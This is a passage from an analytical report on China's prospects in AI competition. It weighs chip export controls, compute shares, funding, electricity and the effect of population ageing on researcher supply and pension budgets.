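| SAS, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The surveys use different definitions, and all of them are more than a year old. Use has since grown fast. Chinese models processed about 140 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) a day in March 2026, up from about 100 billion at the start of 2024. But BOFIT (2026) says the industry's profitability is weak, because firms that publish open models rely largely on future revenue.

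The use of cheap AI isn't yet paying for research, but it could do so indirectly. A factory that cuts costs with AI may pay more tax, and a shopping platform may sell more advertising. The laboratories benefit only if the state or a parent company passes the money on.

Several writers add that China's cheaper approach to AI makes it less vulnerable to a downturn. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes a hypothetical crash after which American companies raise prices, lay off staff and turn to military contracts, leaving much of the world market to cheap Chinese models. The Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng, in *China's AI Strategy*, expects an American bubble to burst and considers China's industry more resilient. Cytera (2026), in *The AI Financial Fault Line*, thinks China's approach may withstand a downturn better.

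Chatham House based its scenario partly on a claim that language models were reaching a plateau, which their progress during 2026 has disproved. A crash could still come because investors overpaid or borrowed too much, but it would hurt China too. China's exports boomed in 2026 largely because of data-centre construction abroad, so a crash would hit the part of its economy that is doing best. CSIS also counts 286 Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges. The data centres that American companies had already built would survive a crash, and new owners could buy them cheaply and keep them running.

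### Infrastructure that outlasts a slump

Wang and Kroeber base their case on the "deep infrastructure" China has already built, which includes power grids, digital networks and the practical knowledge of more than 70 million industrial workers. China has added the equivalent of Britain's electricity supply every year for a quarter of a century, and now generates more electricity than the United States and the European Union together. Slow growth doesn't take any of this away. Wang and Kroeber accept that China's model "virtually guarantees slower economic growth", but think its leaders consider self-sufficiency and technological progress worth the slowdown.

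Having the right suppliers evidently mattered more than money when Apple and Xiaomi tried to make electric cars. Apple had $40 billion in cash when it began considering the idea in 2014, and gave up ten years later. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker worth far less, committed $10 billion in 2021 and had fast cars on the road within a few years, because it could draw on nearby battery makers, electronics suppliers and experienced workers.

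The same comparison favours the United States for the largest AI models, because American companies have easier access to the best chips and the largest cloud networks. A Chinese laboratory with plenty of cash may be in Apple's position. Wang and Kroeber themselves list AI and software among America's remaining advantages.

Chips also wear out or become obsolete much faster than power lines. If chips last five years, a country has to replace a fifth of its stock every year to keep it from shrinking. Past investment gives China cheap electricity and the ability to build quickly, but it can't provide the compute for future models.

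### What to watch for

If American spending doubles again and Chinese models remain only months behind, a follower's costs must be rising more slowly than the leader's, and the worst row of the table above won't apply to China. If the lag grows to a year or more, that would be evidence against the idea that the race is cheaper for a follower, although a chip shortage could also cause the longer lag.

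Chinese laboratories can keep giving models away if they earn enough from paid services. If several start to withhold their best models, or stop training new ones for lack of money, that will show that cheap adoption is not financing research.

Peng's argument can be tested when private investors pull back. If the state then raises AI spending well above 0.5% of GDP, that would show political will can make up for weak markets. If state spending falls along with private investment, the small share of GDP was not a sign that more money was available. An American crash would also test the argument, as long as the comparison includes how far AI investment fell in each country and not just share prices.

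The best test of Zhang's claim about data would come from cities where Chinese and American driverless taxis compete on the same streets. If the Chinese systems, trained on data from more cars but with less compute, turn out safer and cheaper, then adoption and improvement do reinforce each other, as she argues. If the American systems stay ahead with fewer cars, compute probably matters more than she thinks.

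## The case that chips are the tighter limit

Lu Ting, chief China economist at the Japanese bank Nomura, told reporters in June 2026 that Chinese companies could not buy chips in bulk because other countries would not sell to them, which he called a major bottleneck (Ji, 2026, *AI has boosted the US economy*). In November the research firm Capital Economics warned that new American controls could slow both the progress of China's leading models and the spread of AI through its economy (Ma, 2026, *The AI bust is a growing threat to China's economy*). On this view, the supply of chips limits Chinese AI more than a lack of money, customers or engineers does, so the slump does it little harm for now.

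### A formula for telling which limit binds

The compute a country can acquire depends on what its buyers can afford and what suppliers will deliver:

compute acquired = the smaller of (budget ÷ price per unit) and (units obtainable)

Suppose a chip costs 250,000 yuan, including its share of the building and cabling, and suppliers can deliver 200,000 chips a year. A budget of 80 billion yuan would pay for 320,000 chips, but buyers could get only 200,000 and would have 30 billion yuan left over. Raising the budget to 120 billion yuan would not get them any more chips, because supply is the binding constraint.

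Now suppose the budget is only 40 billion yuan. It pays for 160,000 chips, and 40,000 go unsold. Even if suppliers doubled their output or Washington lifted every restriction, buyers could afford only 160,000 at that price. Money is the tighter limit in this case, and another 10 billion yuan would buy the unsold chips.

A real chip shortage is hard to recognise, because buyers with spare money bid up the price. If buyers have 80 billion yuan to spend on 200,000 chips, the price can rise to 400,000 yuan each. They then spend their whole budget and complain that they can't afford more, although the shortage caused the high price. An exhausted budget is therefore weak evidence that money is the limit. A more useful test is whether extra money buys more chips or only raises prices.

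### How a chip shortage drains budgets

Export controls also push Chinese companies towards weaker chips, so they need more of them for the same work. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, rate Huawei's Ascend 910C at about three-quarters of an Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a yardstick. They rate Nvidia's newer B300 at about 2.5 H100s. Replacing 100,000 B300s would take nearly 330,000 910Cs, more than a third of all those sold by the end of March 2026. The extra chips need more buildings, cabling and electricity.

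The higher cost then reduces what companies can spend the following year. A cloud company that takes in 100 yuan and spends 40 on computing and 40 on everything else has 20 left to invest. If weaker chips raise its computing costs to 50 yuan, it has only 10 left, and it can't easily charge more during a price war. The Daily Star blames a combination of weaker hardware, price wars and slow adoption for poor profits in Chinese cloud computing. Analysts expected Alibaba's cloud business to have an operating margin of 9.2% in 2027, less than half that of Google's cloud business.

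A shortage of chips can therefore lead to a shortage of money. The reverse can also happen, because a company with thin margins can't place the large advance orders that would persuade a chip maker to expand.

### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI chips and data centres, estimates that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, as Yam News reported in October. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but about 10% of the computing power. On those figures, the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

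Chinese officials and engineers often quote much higher shares. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China at 21% of global computing capacity and the United States at 46%, according to *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026). His figures probably include ordinary servers, because they are close to the two countries' shares of data-centre power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 gigawatts in the United States, or about 22% and 50% of the worldwide total of about 111 gigawatts.

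| Measure (2026) | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre power capacity | about 22% | about 50% | Calculated from Everlyn and colleagues |
| Computing capacity | 21% | 46% | Li |
| AI compute | about 10% | 72% (acquired since 2022) | Yam News |

All these figures are uncertain. Published estimates of Chinese data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Epoch AI relies mainly on customs records, because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. Those records don't cover chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese buyers, so the figure for China is less certain than the one for America.

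Still, China has a fifth of the world's data centres but a tenth of its AI compute, a gap wide enough to show that its main shortage is not buildings or power. Chips are the most expensive part of an AI data centre, so the gap could mean either that Chinese companies can't obtain better chips or that they can't afford them.

### What Chinese factories can make

The best evidence that chips are scarce comes from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. In September 2026 it shelved plans to sell them abroad because demand in China exceeded supply, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. A company with unsold chips would have had good reason to export them. Some of the demand comes from customers who would prefer Nvidia chips, but they too have money to spend and are waiting for chips to buy.

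Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's main chip for the year, the Ascend 950, has roughly a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100. With a quarter as many chips, each about a seventh as powerful as a B300, Huawei would produce roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's total compute.

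The multiple depends on how one rates the chips. Somala and Bye's figures imply that a B300 equals 3.5 H100s, but Cottier and Bye use 2.5, which would make the gap about 20-fold. The gap is also between two companies, not two countries. Nvidia sells to the whole world, and China has other chip designers and some imported Nvidia chips.

Money alone can't close the gap quickly. A chip's performance depends largely on how densely its maker can pack transistors, and SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can't pack them as densely as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's. Making denser chips requires advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits onto silicon. Export controls restrict the sale of these machines to China, and Somala and Bye doubt that China will have its own before 2030.

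Huawei is trying to get round this in several ways. It plans larger chips, although these cost more and have more defects. It is redesigning its chips to do more calculations with less precise numbers, which suits the newest AI models. It also plans to link 8,192 chips into one system, although communication slows between chips that are far apart. Nvidia connects 72 chips very closely in a single rack. Huawei hopes to stack layers of circuits by 2030, but Nvidia is likely to do that in 2028 with better layers.

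Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, quarterly sales of computing power take about three and a half years to grow 25-fold, which is consistent with Somala and Bye's estimate. China's chip production can therefore grow very fast without raising the country's share of world compute.

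### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries, mostly in Asia. This was legal and let them use chips they could not import. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent companies from getting around the limits on shipping chips by using them remotely, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs American export controls.

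Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China. The threshold is 12 million points of *total processing performance*, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. The rule counts linked data centres together, so splitting the work between them doesn't avoid the limit.

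Operators that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute, people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). If each new model were as close to the American ones as before, doubling that time would raise the average age of Moonshot's latest model from three months to six. That is a substantial delay for an industry usually estimated to be several months behind, but it would not put Moonshot out of the race.

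This is a forecast from anonymous sources about a complete cut-off, which may not happen. The same article reports that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its November date for a model with about 3 trillion *parameters*, the internal numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. The delay has more than one cause. One source blamed it partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and the new rule could delay the model until 2027.

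Distillation and better design let a company do more with the chips it has. Z.AI says a new design lets its latest model match others with three or four times as many parameters. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) suggests wider use of distillation could make the chip controls less effective. The formula measures how much compute China gets, not how good its models are.

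Smuggling adds some chips, but probably too few to change which limit is tighter. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz treats the difference as a possible sign of smuggling. Even if smuggling explains the whole difference, roughly $3 billion over two years is about 3% of what Bank of America expected Chinese companies to spend on AI in 2025 alone. Smugglers may also have used other routes.

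### Electricity

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 2.4 times as much as the United States (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). It plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, more than the European Union now has. Two-thirds of this should come from renewable sources, whose average output over a year is well below their capacity.

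Even so, China's 24 gigawatts of data centres would use only about 2% of the electricity the country generated in 2025 if they ran at full power all year. On the same basis, the 56 gigawatts in the United States would use about 11% of American output. New transmission lines in rich countries can take four to eight years to build, and the United States has to import many of its transformers.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds supercomputers, has called electricity the key constraint on AI and predicted that China will far exceed the rest of the world in computing power. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) agree that energy is the core limit on new data centres, but only outside China. They think controls on chips keep China's total compute well below America's.

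Cheap, plentiful electricity helps China tolerate inefficient chips, because a company that can get enough of them can run three weak chips in place of one good one. But Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows that a well-powered site can still fall far short on compute. Cottier and Bye used satellite photographs of its cooling equipment to estimate that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to AI servers. Three were in use, with computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s (plausible range 36,000 to 141,000). Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI data centres, yet it has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

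If power shortages slowed American construction for several years, China's share of compute could rise without any improvement in its chips. But CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says that by May 2026 chip production had become a binding constraint on building AI compute. American companies may therefore have less trouble with electricity than Musk suggests, at least for now.

### Why money could matter more later

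Lu named chips as one of two obstacles. The other was funding, since America's well-developed capital markets make it easy for companies such as OpenAI to raise money. He estimated that China invests a little over 1 trillion yuan ($148 billion) a year in AI, which as a share of the economy is about a third of the American level. Because China's economy is about two-thirds the size of America's in dollars, it would be spending roughly a fifth as much.

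China has acquired about a seventh as much compute. These estimates are rough and cover different periods, but they suggest that China gets about two-thirds as much compute for each dollar, so most of the gap in compute comes from lower spending. Chips could still be the tighter limit, because companies may be spending less when there are fewer good chips to buy. That explanation is reasonable, but the figures alone can't prove it.

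Money can also become the tighter limit as chip production grows. In the first worked case, buyers had 80 billion yuan and needed 50 billion to buy every available chip. If supply doubles each year at the same price and the budget grows by 25% a year, buying every chip would take the whole budget of 100 billion yuan after one year. After two years, the chips would cost 200 billion yuan and the budget would be 125 billion. Money would then be the tighter limit, even without spending cuts. Falling chip prices would delay the change.

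Logan Wright of Rhodium Group expects finance to prove more decisive than chips, and Somala and Bye's forecast for Huawei makes this more plausible. If Huawei stays four years behind Nvidia while Nvidia's output grows several-fold, Huawei's output must also grow several-fold. Someone in China will have to pay for those chips and the factories that make them.

The stock market gives some reason to worry about this. By late November 2026, Shanghai's technology-heavy STAR 50 index had fallen 44% from its summer high. Yardeni Research, an American investment research firm quoted by Ma, argues that Beijing needs rising share prices to turn cautious savers into investors in AI. Without them, more of the industry could depend on state-owned companies. But the fall does not show that chips are going unsold.

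In late 2026, chips look like the tighter limit on training the strongest models. The case is weaker for the spread of AI through ordinary firms, where low demand matters more. Some Chinese data centres are partly idle because their chips are too weak for the work customers want.

### What looser controls would reveal

If Washington allowed more sales, Chinese companies' total spending on chips would be more informative than the number of Nvidia chips they bought, because they might buy Nvidia chips instead of Huawei ones. If total spending jumped, a shortage of chips had been holding it back. If it stayed flat while orders for Huawei chips fell, budgets had been the limit, although China would still gain compute because each yuan would buy more.

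The United States has already partly loosened its chip export controls. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) introduced case-by-case review of licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips, which BIS had previously presumed it would refuse. The rule also capped shipments of each product to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States.

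This was a poor test, because politics affected demand as well as supply. Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even where licences exist. A company with enough money may still turn down an Nvidia chip because it fears losing access to spare parts, or because Beijing wants it to buy from Huawei. A worldwide shortage would also make the result harder to interpret, since Chinese companies would have to outbid American ones for TSMC's limited supply.

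The November rule provides the opposite test. Data centres elsewhere in Asia have begun seeking American clients to replace Chinese ones, and the hourly rent for a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Losing customers who had been paying for a lot of compute could explain the fall, but technology shares were also falling, which may have reduced demand. Prices inside China after the February deadline should be better evidence. If companies that lose their overseas chips still have the money they were spending on them, they will bid up domestic rents and lengthen Huawei's waiting list.

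## When ageing reaches researchers and the public budget

The recent collapse in China's births can't shrink the supply of AI researchers for a long time, because a researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. Almost everyone who will graduate in China before 2047 is already alive. Pension costs, however, are already rising, and they depend on people who are now in their fifties and older.

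### How fast the population is shrinking

China had 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths in 2025, according to Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026). The population fell by 3.4 million to 1.405 billion, after falling by 1.4 million in 2024. In 2015 there were 16.55 million births, according to the initial figures in Caixin Global's *China’s Total Number of Births Dropped Over 10% Last Year* (2019).

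Most of the decline in births comes from people's choices. The number of women of childbearing age fell 13% over the decade, according to Rhodium Group's *China's Demographic Future Is Now*, so births per woman must have fallen by about 45%. People are marrying and having children later. Couples registered 6.1 million marriages in 2024, 40% fewer than in 2018.

China's *old-age dependency ratio*, people aged 65 and over as a share of the working-age population, reached 23.1% in 2025, overtaking the equivalent ratio for children, which was 22% (Ganglani 2026, *China's elderly now outnumber children for the first time*). China is still younger than the United States on this measure. The American ratio was 28.5% in 2024, according to UN data used in *Population, Power, and Security* by Montoya, Atkinson and colleagues, who expect China to pass the United States in 2036. An older population hasn't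 stopped the United States from leading in AI, but the United States was much richer when it reached China's present ratio, and immigration adds about 0.4% to its population each year, while China has a small net outflow.

Rhodium Group expects China to lose nearly 60 million people between 2026 and 2035. It starts with the number of people at each age and applies the 2024 death rate for that age:

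people aged *x* + 1 next year = people aged *x* this year × (1 − death rate at age *x*)

The calculation then moves the survivors up a year, adds 7.92 million newborns, and repeats. Deaths rise even though the death rate at each age stays the same, because the large generations born in the 1950s are reaching their seventies and eighties. By 2035 about 15 million people die each year and the population falls by 7.6 million a year.

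This method leaves out any further fall in births and any improvement in health care. China would lose about 12 million more people by 2035 if births fell by 3% a year, and 7 or 8 million fewer if death rates fell by 1% a year.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, expects the population to fall by only 0.2% a year. The UN's medium projection lies between that and forecasts of a faster decline. Under the UN projection, China would lose more people within a decade than live in California, according to AllMind's *China Is Set To Lose a Population the Size of California*.

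| Projection | Fall in population over about ten years |
|---|---|
| NDRC | about 28 million |
| UN, medium projection | more than 39 million |
| Rhodium Group | nearly 60 million |

The NDRC's figure looks too low. It implies that China will lose an average of about 2.8 million people a year, fewer than it lost in 2025, even though deaths are almost certain to rise. Births would have to recover strongly to make up the difference. The UN figures date from 2024, before the latest drop in births, but were still the current edition in September 2026.

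Projections for 2100 show a larger decline in China's population, to 633 million in UN figures reported by the Pew Charitable Trusts. They depend mostly on how many children future generations will have, and they have little bearing on AI.

### The supply of graduates until 2047

The table shows when each generation reaches 22, a typical age for finishing a first degree.

| Year of birth | Births (millions) | Turn 22 in |
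|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 16.55 | 2037 |
| 2016 | 17.86 | 2038 |
| 2017 | 17.23 | 2039 |
| 2021 | 10.62 | 2043 |
| 2023 | 9.02 | 2045 |
| 2025 | 7.92 | 2047 |

The number of 22-year-olds in China will fall by more than half between 2038 and 2047, but there will be plenty until then. The population aged 18 to 22 will grow from 79.4 million in 2025 to a peak of 91.3 million in 2034, then drop by 31% between 2035 and 2040, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Shifting Demographics Set to Reshape College Admissions* (2026). Registrations for the national university entrance exam have already fallen for two years, to 12.9 million in 2026, though this is partly because fewer candidates retake it and fewer vocational pupils sign up.

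Universities can also take a larger share of each generation. They admitted 1.44 million postgraduates in 2025, 6% more than the year before, while primary school intake fell by nearly 10%, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Baby Bust Hits Primary Schools as Enrollment Plunges* (2026). The postgraduate intake equals about 9% of a single year's age group. To admit as many in 2047, universities would need about 18% of that year's 22-year-olds. That share is high but possible, though the extra students might be weaker.

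The elite universities, from which AI laboratories recruit heavily, will probably feel the decline last. Times Higher Education's *Ten years to prepare for demographic cliff edge, China warned* (2024) describes a Chinese study that projects total enrolment will peak at about 70 million in 2035 and fall to about 42 million by 2050. Its lead author, the university official He Zubin, expects less prestigious institutions to shrink while elite ones hold steady or grow.

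The total number of researchers will fall much more slowly than the number of new graduates, because careers last much longer than degrees. When the small generation born in 2025 graduates in 2047, the larger generations born between 2015 and 2017 will be 30 to 32, with most of their working lives ahead of them.

A leading laboratory also needs very few people. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base* counted 223 authors on the five papers behind DeepSeek's main models. A dozen laboratories of that size would need about 2,700 people, a tiny share of an age group of 16 million. Population still matters, because if exceptional mathematical ability is equally common in every generation, halving births also halves the number of exceptional mathematicians. But China would not feel that loss until the 2050s, when the smaller generation would be in mid-career.

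China now has more young people than jobs for them. *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng, 2026) reports that unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds who are not students reached 18.9% in August 2026, matching the highest level since the National Bureau of Statistics adopted its current method. The rate usually peaks in August, when new graduates start looking for work. By October it had fallen to 17.2%, compared with 3.9% for people aged 30 to 59, according to TMTPost's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026).

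These figures cover shop assistants as well as engineers, so they don't show that AI companies can easily fill senior posts, but they suggest that China is wasting some of the talent in its last large generations. A computer science graduate who spends five years delivering meals is unlikely to become a senior researcher, and after 2040 there will be far fewer graduates to replace those who gave up.

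### Where AI researchers choose to work

Top researchers are so few that a change in where they choose to live could affect China sooner than a change in births. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States and ten had moved back to China, including Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot.

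Data on a hundred people already established in America can't show what younger researchers are doing. Sheehan and Zhuang also report that Chinese institutions' share of top NeurIPS researchers rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. More Chinese researchers were staying at home from the start. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Tsinghua University in Beijing was the most common affiliation among authors at NeurIPS in 2025, ahead of Google.

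DeepSeek is an example of what researchers trained in China can do, since more than half of the DeepSeek authors Stanford HAI studied had never left the country to study or work. Johnston and Zegart (2026), in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, found that 70% of the contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Much of the apparent conflict with Sheehan and Zhuang's result comes from the samples, because people who helped build DeepSeek's models were more likely than other Chinese researchers to live in China.

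Returning could also take longer than six years. Tech Buzz China and China Research Collective's *China AI Atlas*, an early version of a database of conference authors, suggests that researchers who return do so seven to ten years after their doctorates. If the delay is real, the large groups who left around 2020 are only now reaching the stage at which they decide whether to return. The *Atlas* also finds that 79% of those with Chinese doctorates now work in China.

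Evidence from other sciences gives some idea of how much returning researchers would help China in AI. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* summarises a study of elite journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences, which found that the number of scientists returning to China grew from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Local scientists who co-wrote a paper with a returnee improved their own citation scores by about 8% that year and 15% three years later. The gains were largest in chemistry and physics and weak in the life sciences, so they may not carry over to AI.

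China's technology centres also attract young people from the rest of the country. Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek, had 24,000 more deaths than births in 2024 but gained about 450,000 people through migration, according to Rhodium Group. Poorer provinces will run short of young workers well before Hangzhou or Beijing does.

### The pension arithmetic

Public money is a more immediate problem. In a pension system where today's workers pay for today's pensioners, the cost to each worker is:

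contribution rate = average pension as a share of the average wage ÷ workers per pensioner

Rhodium Group estimates that China had 4.4 working-age people for each elderly person in 2024, and expects 3.5 in 2030 and 2.8 in 2035. If everyone of working age worked and every elderly person drew a pension worth 40% of the average wage, the contribution needed to fund pensions would rise from 9.1% of wages to 11.4% and then 14.3%. A government that doesn't want to raise contributions or cut pensions has to cover the difference another way.

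In practice, the ratio of working-age to older people is lower, because many Chinese people retire at 60 or earlier. At the end of 2025, China had 851 million people aged 16 to 59 and 323 million aged 60 or over, according to Anadolu Agency's *Çin'in başkenti Pekin'in nüfusunun üçte birinin 2035'te 60 yaş ve üstü olacağı*. That is 2.6 people of working age for each older person.

The state already pays part of the cost of ageing. The *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026), from China's Ministry of Finance, gives the accounts of the social insurance funds, which cover pensions, health care and unemployment.

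| Social insurance funds, 2025 | Trillion yuan | Change on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 9.12 | +3.3% |
| Government subsidies | 2.91 | +10.8% |
| Total income, including interest and other items | 12.60 | +4.9% |
| Spending | 11.14 | +5.4% |
| Reserves at the end of the year | 15.96 | |

The subsidies made up 10.1% of general budget spending and were about four times what Bank of America expected Chinese companies to spend on AI that year. They rose by about 280 billion yuan from 2024, an increase equal to nearly three-quarters of the central government's science budget.

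The funds had a surplus of 1.46 trillion yuan with the subsidies, but would have had a deficit of about the same size without them. Rhodium Group calculates that the reserves would last about 11 years in that case. Most of the problem is pensions, which cost 6.9 trillion yuan in 2024 against 5.8 trillion in income. In 2019 the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences warned that the state pension fund could run out of money by 2035. The government can prevent this if it keeps raising its subsidies, but that moves the burden to the general budget.

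That burden could grow fast. In 2025 spending exceeded contributions by 2 trillion yuan. If both kept growing at their 2025 rates, the gap would reach about 6.2 trillion yuan in 2035. If the general budget grew 4% a year, the gap would rise from 7% of the budget to nearly 15%. This projection is rough because it extends a single year's growth rates over ten years, but a wider gap is hard to avoid with the number of workers per elderly person falling by more than a third.

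Having fewer children lightens the burden because China needs fewer schools and teachers. It closed or merged 7,200 primary schools in 2024. Montoya and colleagues put the number of children and elderly people at 43.5 for every 100 people of working age in 2025, down from 46.1 in 2000. However, parents pay much of the cost of raising children, while pensioners rely more on the state. Stuart Gietel-Basten, a public policy professor in Hong Kong, told Ganglani that the costs of ageing fall more heavily on pensions, health care and long-term care.

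China also spends little on welfare. MERICS's *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* (2026) estimates social expenditure at 11% of GDP, compared with around 20% in Bulgaria and 31% in Germany. Beijing could protect its technology budget by keeping pensions low. But families would then keep saving for old age, which would prolong the weak demand that hurts AI companies at home.

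### Retirement and birth policy

China is gradually raising the retirement age, from 60 to 63 for men, from 55 to 58 for women in white-collar jobs, and from 50 to 55 for women in blue-collar jobs. Each extra year of work adds a year of contributions and removes a year of pension. A man who starts work at 23, retires at 60 and dies at 80 contributes for 37 years and draws a pension for 20. If he retires at 63, he contributes for 40 years and draws for 17, which raises his years of contributions per year of pension by 27%.

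That would offset a large part of the coming fall in workers per elderly person, but the change takes 15 years to phase in. Zang points out in *Can Beijing Preserve Growth and Stability amid Rapid Demographic Change?* that rural and informal workers gain little, because their pensions are poor and their jobs are often physically demanding. Women who work longer also have less time to look after grandchildren and elderly parents.

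Policies to raise births are cheaper and have shown no clear effect. Since 2025 the government has paid parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three. The programme costs about 100 billion yuan a year and covers more than 30 million children, according to INP-WealthPK. Births in 2025 are a poor test of it, because Beijing announced the payment in July, when most of that year's babies had already been born or conceived. But Rhodium Group notes that Singapore has used similar measures for years, and its fertility rate still fell to a record low of 0.87 children per woman in 2025.

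In October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for efforts to stabilise births. Yang Zekun, a researcher at Renmin University interviewed in China Daily's *Strategic call to cushion demographic changes* (2026), argues that families' trust that support will last matters more than the size of one year's payment. He may be right, but a baby born in 2027 won't turn 22 until 2049. Until then, a successful birth policy would add to state spending on nurseries and schools without adding any engineers.

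Zang argues that Beijing can afford to pursue any two of higher productivity through technology, better welfare and more births, but not all three. For now, birth policy hardly competes with the other two for money, because child payments cost about a thirtieth of what the state pays into social insurance. Subsidies large enough to persuade people to have more children would compete with them.

### How long the race lasts

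Forecasts for AI that can do most skilled intellectual work range from a few years away to the middle of the century or later. The table lists several possible end dates alongside the demographic figures.

| If the race lasts until | Supply of new graduates | Working-age people per elderly person |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Still growing | 3.5 |
| 2035 | Just past its peak | 2.8 |
| 2040 | College-age population about a fifth below 2025 | Lower still |
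| 2047 | Half as many 22-year-olds as now | Lower still |

If the forecasts of a short race are right, ageing will barely affect the outcome, and chips, money and customers will matter far more. China would reach 2030 with more people of university age than it has today, and it could borrow to cover several years of higher pension costs.

If the race runs into the late 2030s, ageing would strain the public budget before it reduced the supply of new researchers. Pension subsidies would be much larger by then, but the generations born around 2015 would still be entering laboratories. China would face both a costly elderly population and a small supply of new researchers only if the race continued past the mid-2040s. Beckley's prediction of a shrinking national surplus is most convincing in that case. Even then, AI that could do much of the research would reduce the need for human researchers.

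Ageing will affect the spread of AI through the economy more than it will affect the race to build the best model, because that spread will take decades under almost any forecast. Over that time, ageing will use up public money and change what customers need.

### Signs that pensions are displacing technology

Pensions have not displaced technology spending so far. MERICS found that between 2019 and 2025, national budget spending grew by 51% on social security, 27% on science and technology, and 20% overall. Science and technology's share of the total still rose slightly. Wang (2026) reports in *Sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year* that the central science budget for 2026 rises by 10% to 426 billion yuan, against 5.5% for central spending as a whole. The finance minister expects science and technology spending to reach nearly 1.3 trillion yuan when local governments are included, according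 to the Henan provincial government's *China's fiscal expenditure to reach record high in 2026* (2026).

Beijing has avoided the choice partly by borrowing. General budget revenue fell by 1.7% in 2025, but combined spending on areas such as education, social security and health care rose by 9.5%, according to Bloomberg's *China Runs Record Budget Deficit as Social Spending Growth Soars* (2026). The government's broad deficit reached 12.7 trillion yuan, about 9% of GDP. Interest already makes up almost a fifth of the central government's own spending, more than twice the share that goes to science. In the first two months of 2026, interest payments across all levels of government rose by 22%.

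If ageing were displacing research spending, science and technology's share of the national budget would fall over several years while social security's share kept rising. If interest payments grew faster than pensions, past borrowing would be the more likely cause. The figures would also have to include money outside the general budget, such as the 800 billion yuan of special treasury bonds that Beijing spent on strategic projects and security in 2025, because a change in accounting could otherwise look like a cut.

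If ageing squeezes science spending, the effect will probably appear first in local budgets, because local governments pay for much of both science and social security. Provinces in the north-east are ageing fast and losing young people, while Guangdong's college-age population will keep growing until 2038. If science spending fell most in the provinces where pension costs rose fastest, even after allowing for lost land revenue, pensions would be the likely cause. If it fell about equally in old and young provinces, the property slump or the debt would be a better explanation.

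## Whether AI and robots can make up for fewer workers

A country can support more pensioners with fewer workers as long as each worker produces more every year. China did this easily while its productivity was growing fast, but that growth has slowed too. AI and robots would have to make up for the missing workers while other sources of productivity growth weaken.

### How far productivity growth has slowed

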